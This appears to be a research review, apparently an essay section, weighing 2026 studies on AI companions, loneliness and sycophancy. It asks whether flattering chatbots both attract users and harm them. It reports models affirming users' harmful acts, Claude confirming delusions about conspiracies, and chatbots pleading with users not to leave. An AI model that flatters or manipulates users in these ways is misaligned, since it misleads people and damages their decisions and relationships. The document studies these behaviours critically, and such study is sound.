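A longer study has a similar weakness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with their chatbots had lower well-being, which was linked mainly to spending less time with people in person. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start, but they measured chatbot use, time with people and final well-being in the same follow-up survey. Chatbots may therefore have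 replaced friends, or people may have turned to chatbots after losing friends. The associations were also weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the follow-up survey.

### Companionship and loneliness

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing at random who talks to a chatbot. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on one of the largest such trials, from the research network CESifo. For 28 days, half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant, but by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people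 less inclined to call someone or go out.

This is stronger evidence of harm than the OpenAI and MIT correlation, because a break-up is equally likely in both groups. Osmonbekov does not give the size of the effects, so they may be small. The researchers also told people to chat, and people who choose to seek out a companion may benefit more.

Some trials have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use and seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so some lonely people may be avoiding something that would do them good.

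A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) gave a less favourable result. Its 296 participants, all new students, texted a fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by 2% in both other groups. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam did improve students' mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks students who chatted with Sam may have missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

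The comparison was not entirely fair to the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had briefly met in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. Students also have plenty of people around them, and UBC's researchers suggest that a chatbot might do more for isolated elderly people. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but the result is only suggestive because there was no comparison group.

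Design probably matters too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial among American college students of Flourish, the app that made no appeals at goodbye. Flourish's chatbot leads users into short exercises based on well-being research. The review of hyper attachment summarises what appears to be the same trial and reports that students with the app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with those without it.

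A chatbot can relieve loneliness after each chat and still leave a person lonelier after a month. Someone who feels better after talking to it on a lonely evening may not phone a friend, and after a few weeks of this they may have seen less of their friends. The lost meals and visits in the French trial fit this explanation. Someone with nobody to phone loses no such contact, so the relief may be purely a benefit.

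In the Oxford trial, participants who discussed personal troubles with the chatbot ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to it only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that participants missed the benefit of spending the time differently, more than that the conversations harmed them directly. Luettgau's trial found no lasting difference in well-being between people who had received personal advice and people who had chatted about hobbies.

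### Telling useful return from compulsive return

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A company can't tell whether it has achieved this without finding out why people come back.

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure a person gets from something, from *wanting*, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues tracked the two separately in chatbot users. To measure liking, they asked participants after each session how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. To measure wanting, they asked each week how sad participants felt when conversations ended. They then sorted participants by how their answers changed over the month.

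| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 14% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 18% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fitted what the researchers call a dependency profile, which is not a diagnosis. Most of these cases were not due to warmth. The published odds ratio implies that about 21% of people with a cold version fitted the profile, compared with 25% of those with a warm one, or one additional person for every 23 who got the warm version. Among people who had a warm version and also discussed personal matters, it was one additional person for every 11. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can reasonably be sad to lose a tool that helps them.

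Tests of whether users want a feature should also measure whether it benefits them. A company could remove a feature, such as the question at the end of a reply, for a random group of users and check a week later whether they and the other users had got what they came for. If the group without the question left sooner and was just as satisfied, the extra time was worth little to users. The question was useful if that group left sooner with their problems half solved. The same test would work for memory and for messages that the assistant sends first, provided it ran for weeks and included questions about sleep, friends and mood.

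Another check is to compare people's use of an assistant with their own plans. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the long-run self decides whether a visit is worthwhile and the impulsive self prolongs it. A company could ask people, when they are not chatting, how much they want to use the assistant in the coming week and which reminders or personas they would choose. Someone who regularly stays much longer than they intended, and says afterwards that they regret it, is probably acting on impulse. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during long sessions, so OpenAI could compare people who receive the suggestion with people who do not, and later ask both groups whether they are glad they spent the time.

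Researchers can also watch what people do once nobody is paying or reminding them. After the UBC trial ended, the students most likely to carry on were those who had texted another person, which was also the activity that had helped most. Those who had used the chatbot were less likely to continue. The Harvard experiment found the opposite over a few minutes, when people stayed to hear a promised secret without expecting to enjoy it.

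## Studies that measure preference and harm together

A company's logs record whether people come back to an assistant, but not whether it did them any good. Academic trials usually measure well-being but pay participants to keep chatting, so they don't show whether people would return unpaid. Finding out whether the same trait both attracts and harms users requires measuring both effects together. Four studies from 2026 tried to do this for sycophancy or a similar trait. The best known, by Cheng and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in March and is the source of the claim that the feature that causes harm also drives engagement.

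### How much more often models side with the user

The *Science* paper studies social sycophancy, its term for a model affirming the user's actions or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model flatters the user while contradicting them. Earlier research mostly counted agreement with false statements, so it would have missed this.

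Besides the 2,000 Reddit posts, the researchers gave the eleven models 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another language model labelled the replies, and the researchers calculated the share that endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that took a clear position.

Cheng and colleagues' headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. That figure must be in percentage points, because an earlier version of the paper, released in October 2025, gives counts for each model that show a much larger relative increase. On the advice questions, the models endorsed the user in 77 to 94% of their clear replies, or about 87% on average, while the human rate was 39%. The gap is 48 percentage points, whereas a relative increase of 49% would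 put the models at only 58%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

This calculation leaves out most of the replies. Annotators could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality, so the researchers dropped every reply that did not clearly endorse or reject what the user had done. The table includes those replies, using the counts from the earlier version.

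| Replies to advice questions | Humans | Average of the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly endorse the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly disapprove of it | 19% | 3% |
| Take no clear position | 68% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did. The gap was wider for criticism. Humans were about six times as likely as the models to express clear disapproval when someone asked for advice.

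The human replies came from professional advice columnists and highly rated Reddit comments, and may be blunter than a friend's would be. In one Reddit dispute, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because a park had no bins. The top comment explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

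The other two sets of prompts are harder to interpret. A model that answered at random would have sided with the writer in about half of the Reddit disputes, so the 51% that Cheng's team found could reflect either flattery or poor judgement. The team had no human comparison for the harmful acts. The models endorsed 47% of these on average, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. This range suggests that developers have considerable control over how readily a model approves. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates do not describe the leading assistants of late 2026.

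### How agreement changed people's view of a conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to measure the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a single reply, which either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users.

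In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathic in both cases. The table compares people who got agreement with those who got disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
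|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies presented as coming from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. On the seven-point scales, the live chat changed people's belief that they were right by about one point and their willingness to make amends by half a point.

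In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box, but nobody received these letters. At least one of the experiments also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which may have encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had read.

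Neither a warm style nor the supposed source affected these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. In the live chats, participants were about as likely to call the agreeing model objective or unbiased as the disapproving one (7% and 8% of written comments). People who believe they got a fair hearing have no reason to rate the model lower. But the agreeing model had given them less information, since it raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten of its messages.

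The people who became less willing to apologise also liked the model more. Compared with the group that got disapproval, they rated its quality higher, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. In the live chat, their intention to return was 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. A single change to the model therefore made it more appealing and made people less willing to repair a relationship, as expected from the argument about incentives.

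The size of both effects depends on the comparison. One model backed everyone and the other condemned everyone, so part of the 13% probably reflects a dislike of being condemned. The researchers considered a neutral condition but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The agreeing model was realistic, since the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often when given the same live conversations. No product on sale resembled the disapproving model, so companies are unlikely to be choosing between the two.

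It is also uncertain how many participants were worse off. For the live chats, the researchers looked for disputes in which reasonable people could take either side, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. Some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have owed anyone an apology. The experiments also recorded only what people intended to do, which can be a poor guide to how much they actually use a chatbot. In the Harvard experiments on farewells, a chatbot that begged people to stay kept them chatting longer, although people who read the exchange said it would make them want to quit.

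### What Claude's users rated highly

The people in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations had chosen the product and brought their own problems to it. In the study, Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

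Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Sharma's team calculates that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

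Sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on it. Some users claimed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof.

Disempowerment potential is broader than sycophancy and is not the same as harm. Someone who repeatedly asks Claude to write their messages to a romantic partner scores highly for actions, even if every message is sensible and conveys what they mean. A patient who follows a good doctor's orders might also score highly. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that doctors' power over patients creates potential for disempowerment, which good practice keeps in check.

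In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. The researchers found consistent patterns across subjects, which suggests that subject alone doesn't explain the result. Coding conversations, for example, could have lowered the average, since users press thumbs-down when their code fails and few of these conversations count as disempowering.

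Ratings fell below average when users regretted messages Claude had written, but not when they had adopted a false belief. Many of the users with false beliefs had acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements, and some had lost money or got into legal trouble. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

The low ratings for regretted messages partly reflect the method, because the classifier identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. It would mostly miss people who sent a message they should have regretted but did not. The ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because they show that thumbs-up data can favour conversations in which users were apparently misled, sometimes to their serious harm.

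Sharma's team found a weaker link between preference and harm when they turned from ratings to training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a standard Anthropic preference model to choose among the replies by best-of-N selection. As N rose, the share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little.

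If the preference model had copied the thumbs data, the share should have risen. Anthropic's training signal was apparently better than raw approval, but it did little to correct the problem. An average can stay flat when there are increases on some prompts and decreases on others, the pattern Shapira's team found with factual questions. The grading also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and this noise would make a real effect harder to see.

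The study covers single conversations, so it cannot show which users came back, but it did find severe dependence on Claude in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some of these users asked Claude what to do before almost every action, even whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. The more dependent a user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have disempowerment potential. This does not show that bad advice made people dependent, because someone in a crisis may both rely more on an assistant and be easier to mislead.

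Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Training on user approval might produce such a rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

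Unlike Cheng's experiments and the Claude data, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. The May 2026 paper, by researchers mostly at Oxford and Stanford, reports five studies with 3,075 people. GPT-4o tended to agree with users even without instructions to do so. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers had the model write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language. Some of the studies also included a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

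In one study, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that about 125 and 102 people chose the other two.

People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that asks users which assistant they want to keep talking to may therefore get a different winner than if it asks which one gave better advice.

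Three turns with each version are too few to show whether a preference lasts. In the Oxford trial of warm chatbots, people's initial preference for warmth shrank by more than half over twenty sessions. The preference for agreement seems to last longer. In another of the five studies, 1,364 people had either twelve conversations over three weeks with one of the three versions or none. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also felt more understood, and this difference grew over time.

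The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm. Participants discussed possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. Compared with the other groups, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot got more self-focused advice and reported stronger intentions to act on it.

By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small. A randomly chosen member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, but its members became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

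The paper attributes this to people judging their friends against the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, although these participants felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. People with a narrower gap were less satisfied with their social lives. The effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties.

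Participants in the sycophantic group were no less intellectually humble than those in the neutral group, no more inclined to think themselves better than average, and in no worse a mood. The social satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on it. Larger effects may take more than three weeks to develop, or the effect may never grow.

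In a further experiment, reported in a footnote, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This result and the *Science* finding can both be right, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures. But together they suggest that some of the difference Cheng's team found arose because the disapproving model made people more contrite. If so, a company that replaced a neutral assistant with a flattering one would do less harm per conversation than the *Science* figures imply.

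The trial does not show whether people would have returned without being paid. The researchers paid participants for each session and gave a $10 bonus for completing all twelve, which 84% did. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. Sycophancy may do little to keep people coming back, but the payments probably kept many people who would otherwise have left.

### An ordinary chatbot in the comparison

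In an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour, which people might actually use. Lee (2026) describes the design and results in a Korean-language article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

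People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

Cheng's team had found something similar when it ran ordinary models on its participants' conversations. If default chatbots already have most of the appeal of deliberately validating ones, a company may gain little by adding more agreement and could lose users by removing it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time, which is consistent with companies having little to gain from it.

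The harm to users in this experiment was a missed opportunity to think. Lee points out that Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, not whether they made better decisions. People may also have written longer messages because they were arguing with the chatbot. Each person had only one conversation, and someone who is upset may reasonably want comfort before counterarguments.

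Lee also cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 449 (44%) had used it for mental health or counselling, and 18% of that group (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on the AI's advice. The survey does not show whether the advice was sycophantic or the decisions were bad.

### Missing data on who comes back

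The table sets the four studies beside three earlier pieces of evidence that recorded people's actual use.

| Study | Approval | Intended return | Actual return | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Rated quality and trust | Yes | No | Less willingness to make amends, measured at once |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs-up on real conversations | No | No | Signs of false belief or regret in the transcript |
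| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Ratings after each session | Choice of which version to continue with | No, because sessions were paid | Lower social satisfaction after three weeks |
| Hall and Hart | Liking and enjoyment | Yes | No | Less learning, by users' own account |
| OpenAI's test of HH | Users' preference | No | Yes, according to employees | No |
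| Chai's live tests | In one test | No | Yes, on day 30 | No |
| OpenAI and MIT's trial | No | No | Time spent, with a daily minimum | Loneliness and dependence |

None of these studies randomly gave people a more or less sycophantic assistant, let them decide whether to keep using it, and then checked how they were doing. The experiments on sycophancy measured some form of harm, but not whether people came back without being paid. The companies' tests tracked whether users came back, without measuring harm. Only the OpenAI and MIT trial recorded both actual use and well-being for the same people, but it did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, and neither did the year-long survey of Character.AI users.

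Until someone publishes such a study, the claim that sycophancy both harms people and brings them back depends on combining results from different groups, such as Cheng's participants and HH's users. This could mislead, because the users who came back to HH may mostly have been asking about recipes and code, while the people harmed by flattery may have been a small group whose visits hardly affected the total.

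Such a study would be small by a company's standards. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the drop in social satisfaction. It would be harder to reach people who had stopped using the assistant, because a survey inside the app would miss them.

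## Whether users want more agreement than they get

The argument about incentives assumes that users favour agreeable responses. If they always preferred more agreement, a company would gain by making its assistant ever more flattering, and assistants should have grown steadily more sycophantic. The broadest test so far found no demand for extra sycophancy and no recent trend towards it.

### An experiment with thirty decisions

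In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann had 1,510 American adults each complete ten tasks from a set of thirty. In one task, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they decided how much money to send to a stranger or estimated a tax bill.

1. The participant read about the decision and said which way they were leaning.
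2. A computer randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one.
3. Those with a chatbot discussed the decision with it for up to four minutes.
4. The participant made a final decision.
5. Those with a chatbot rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task.

The ordinary chatbot had instructions that imitated products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus a request to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both ran on GPT-4o in about half the conversations and on GPT-5.2 in the rest. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

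Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect. About 82% expected it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning, but it did the opposite. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, and it made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

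The economists think participants learned from the arguments against their leaning and allowed for the chatbot's bias. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. Most of the tasks have no correct answer, so a narrower gap does not prove that people decided better.

Participants did not know which chatbot they had. The table shows how their reactions differed, with the effect of a newer model for comparison.

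| Reaction | More sycophantic instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The drop of 1.5 points could be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from a drop of about 3 points to no change, which nearly rules out a preference for the more sycophantic version. The newer model had a much larger effect on whether people wanted the same chatbot again.

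Conlon and Schwardmann sent the tasks' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 developers to see what companies were selling. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none matched the more sycophantic chatbot. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The economists suggest that companies may already be near users' "bliss point", beyond which more agreement makes the product less attractive.

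That reading goes slightly beyond the data. Nearly three-quarters of the 102 models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and the experiment did not include a chatbot that agreed less than the ordinary one. Most developers might therefore still attract users by making their models somewhat more agreeable. None of the tasks concerned a participant's own quarrel with a friend or partner, where flattery is most common.

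### Why other studies found a preference for sycophancy

Studies in which people prefer the sycophantic chatbot have mostly compared it with something less agreeable than an ordinary product. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a disapproving model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of participants chose it, but the only alternatives were a challenging chatbot and one stripped of validation. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that people consistently chose chatbots that agreed with their politics over chatbots that argued with them. These results show that people dislike losing agreement, but people may still not want more of it than they already get.

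How much agreement users want also depends on the subject. Someone estimating the tax on a bonus wants the right number, while someone describing a fight with their sister may mainly want sympathy. Participants in the studies also faced different choices. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose a chatbot for a new task, so they had reason to think about its usefulness. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot to continue a personal conversation tended to say it understood them best.

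Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini at four levels of agreement. One version had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

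The researchers then had 200 people discuss public questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one, and people found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. It also can't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it. The number of messages people exchanged did not differ significantly between versions, so lower satisfaction did not measurably reduce engagement, at least in short, paid conversations.

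These findings could all be true if an assistant's appeal rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. In the invented example below, agreement runs from 0 to 100, and appeal equals 80 − (agreement − 60)²/50.

| Version | Agreement | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns the user | 10 | 30 |
| Has all validation removed | 40 | 72 |
| Ordinary product | 60 | 80 |
| More sycophantic | 70 | 78 |

The more sycophantic version easily beats the one that condemns the user and narrowly beats the one without validation, but loses slightly to the ordinary product. Depending on which two versions a researcher compared, they could conclude that people love sycophancy or mildly dislike it.

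Kirk and colleagues found that users' preference for warmth, a related trait, rises to a peak and then falls, with the typical 2025 model just short of the peak. The evidence for sycophancy is less consistent. Naveed and Fain's ratings level off after the ordinary version and do not clearly fall, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured only a tiny fall.

If the curve is right, a company that follows user approval will move towards the peak from either side, making a blunt assistant more agreeable and a gushing one less so. The backlash against GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 suggests that a company can overshoot, even with a version that performed best in its usage test. The first premise should therefore be that users favour agreement up to a certain level.

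This is only partly reassuring, because the level of agreement users like best may still be harmful. The agreeing chatbot in Cheng's experiments was about as agreeable as ordinary models, so a company can do the harm her team measured without exceeding that level. A company already at the level users like best also loses approval if it reduces agreement, though only a little if the reduction is small. In the example, reducing agreement from 60 to 55 lowers appeal by half a point, while reducing it to 40 lowers appeal by eight.

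The peak probably also differs between people and subjects. A company that offers everyone the same assistant has to settle for an average, but a company that adapts its assistant to each user could find each person's peak, which for some people may be much higher than the average.

### How users notice flattery and work around it

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. A random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time.

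Some users notice sycophancy without prompting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on about 144,000 posts and comments from the second half of 2025, collected by searching Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for words related to flattery. Users had devised their own tests. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Others asked a rival assistant the same question, or asked ChatGPT again with a different slant and saw the answer change.

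Many users resented the praise and agreement they found. One wrote that they had abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it came from ChatGPT's praise. Another could no longer trust the assistant's judgement because it told them they were right whenever they objected.

The most common remedy was writing standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Some users worded their questions to avoid hinting at the answer they hoped for, for example by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether bananas had made them ill. Others skipped the compliments, switched to a competitor, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The forum's members are unusually interested in ChatGPT, so these habits may be rare among ordinary users.

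A company can't easily see this resentment in its figures. A user who skims past the praise still counts as active, and one who has written instructions against flattery has less reason to complain about the default.

A user who skips an assistant's compliments may also fail to notice which arguments it left out, and this omission is the more influential part of sycophancy. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how Rathje's team separated validation from facts by having some chatbots only agree or disagree while others also gave evidence. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts were the main reason people's views became more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did.

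### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Even a company that never rewarded agreement might end up with a sycophantic assistant. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show how this could happen in a mathematical model. (This is the economist Xiaoyu Cheng. Myra Cheng led the experiments on personal conflicts.)

In the model, a user already has a rough answer in mind, such as how much weight a diet will take off. The company advertises its assistant as highly reliable, but the user doesn't know whether it is that reliable on diets. The company wants her to think so. An honest assistant starts from the user's expectation and moves towards the evidence it has:

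Honest answer = expectation + β × (evidence − expectation)

Here β is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the assistant's evidence is more reliable. A reliable assistant therefore tends to give answers further from what users expected. An assistant that is less reliable than advertised can look more reliable by exaggerating. If users never check its answers, the company's best policy is to multiply every departure from the user's expectation by √(β_H/β_L), where β_H is the advertised reliability and β_L the real one.

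With the paper's example values of 0.97 and 0.3, the multiplier is 1.8. Suppose the user expects the diet to take off 2 kg and the honest answer is 4 kg. The assistant multiplies the 2 kg difference by 1.8 and says 5.6 kg. Checking reduces this exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The best answer for the company falls to about 4.4 kg if users check a quarter of all answers at random, and to 4.1 kg if they check every answer.

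People may instead accept an answer they expected and look up one that surprises them. Checking tends to hurt a less reliable assistant, because even its honest answers are further from the truth than those of an assistant that met the advertised standard. The company therefore gains from giving answers close to what users already believe, which they are unlikely to check. Cheng and Reshidi work out a case in which users almost never check expected answers but check about a quarter of very surprising ones. The company's best policy in that case is to shift about 85% of answers towards what the user expects and exaggerate the rest. In the diet example, the assistant would give a figure between 2 and 4 kg.

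Sycophancy varies by topic. For a given level of advertised reliability, it diminishes on topics where the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised, and also on topics where it has almost no information and has to exaggerate to look informed. It becomes more widespread as the advertised reliability approaches perfection.

If the model is right, a company that removed the preference for agreement from its training data would still leave another cause of sycophancy in place. Users might, for instance, press thumbs-down whenever they catch an error, but catch mainly the surprising ones. Their ratings would then favour expected answers even if nobody enjoyed agreement. If users were persuaded to check everything equally, the AI would exaggerate instead of flattering them.

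The model is a proof about incentives and does not show that any company trains its assistant this way. It also fits personal advice less well than factual questions. If users never checked advice about a quarrel, the model would predict an assistant that disagrees with them too much, the opposite of what researchers find. It predicts sycophancy only if people are more likely to seek a second opinion after hearing that they were wrong than after hearing that they were right. That seems plausible, but Cheng and Reshidi assume it and do not measure it.

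### Whether companies should override what users like

If users already get about as much agreement as they like, anyone who wants companies to provide less has to explain why users should not have what they prefer. Adults are free to spend an evening with a friend who always takes their side, and nobody thinks the friend needs correcting. A user who asks about a relationship also knows it first-hand, while the assistant has only read a few paragraphs about it. Letting a company decide which of a billion people need to hear that they are wrong may be more worrying than letting its assistant flatter them.

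Some people also have good reasons to want validation. Using a rough count of emotional words, Noshin and colleagues found about as many positive as negative discussions of ChatGPT's agreeableness. People dealing with trauma or isolation wrote that its support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One user defended a divorcing woman who had found ChatGPT helpful even though it never challenged her, arguing that outsiders did not know what she had been through. The measured harms are mostly small, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment an ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, made people's answers more accurate.

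One reply is that users sometimes reject what they chose, like the Claude users who regretted sending messages it had written for them. A company that gives weight to these later judgements is following the user's own standards. But this reply works only for people who change their minds, and most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs did not. Claiming that they would regret it if they knew the truth relies on someone else's view of the truth, which is what the objection is about. A person can also regret a decision and still be glad that nobody stopped them from making it.

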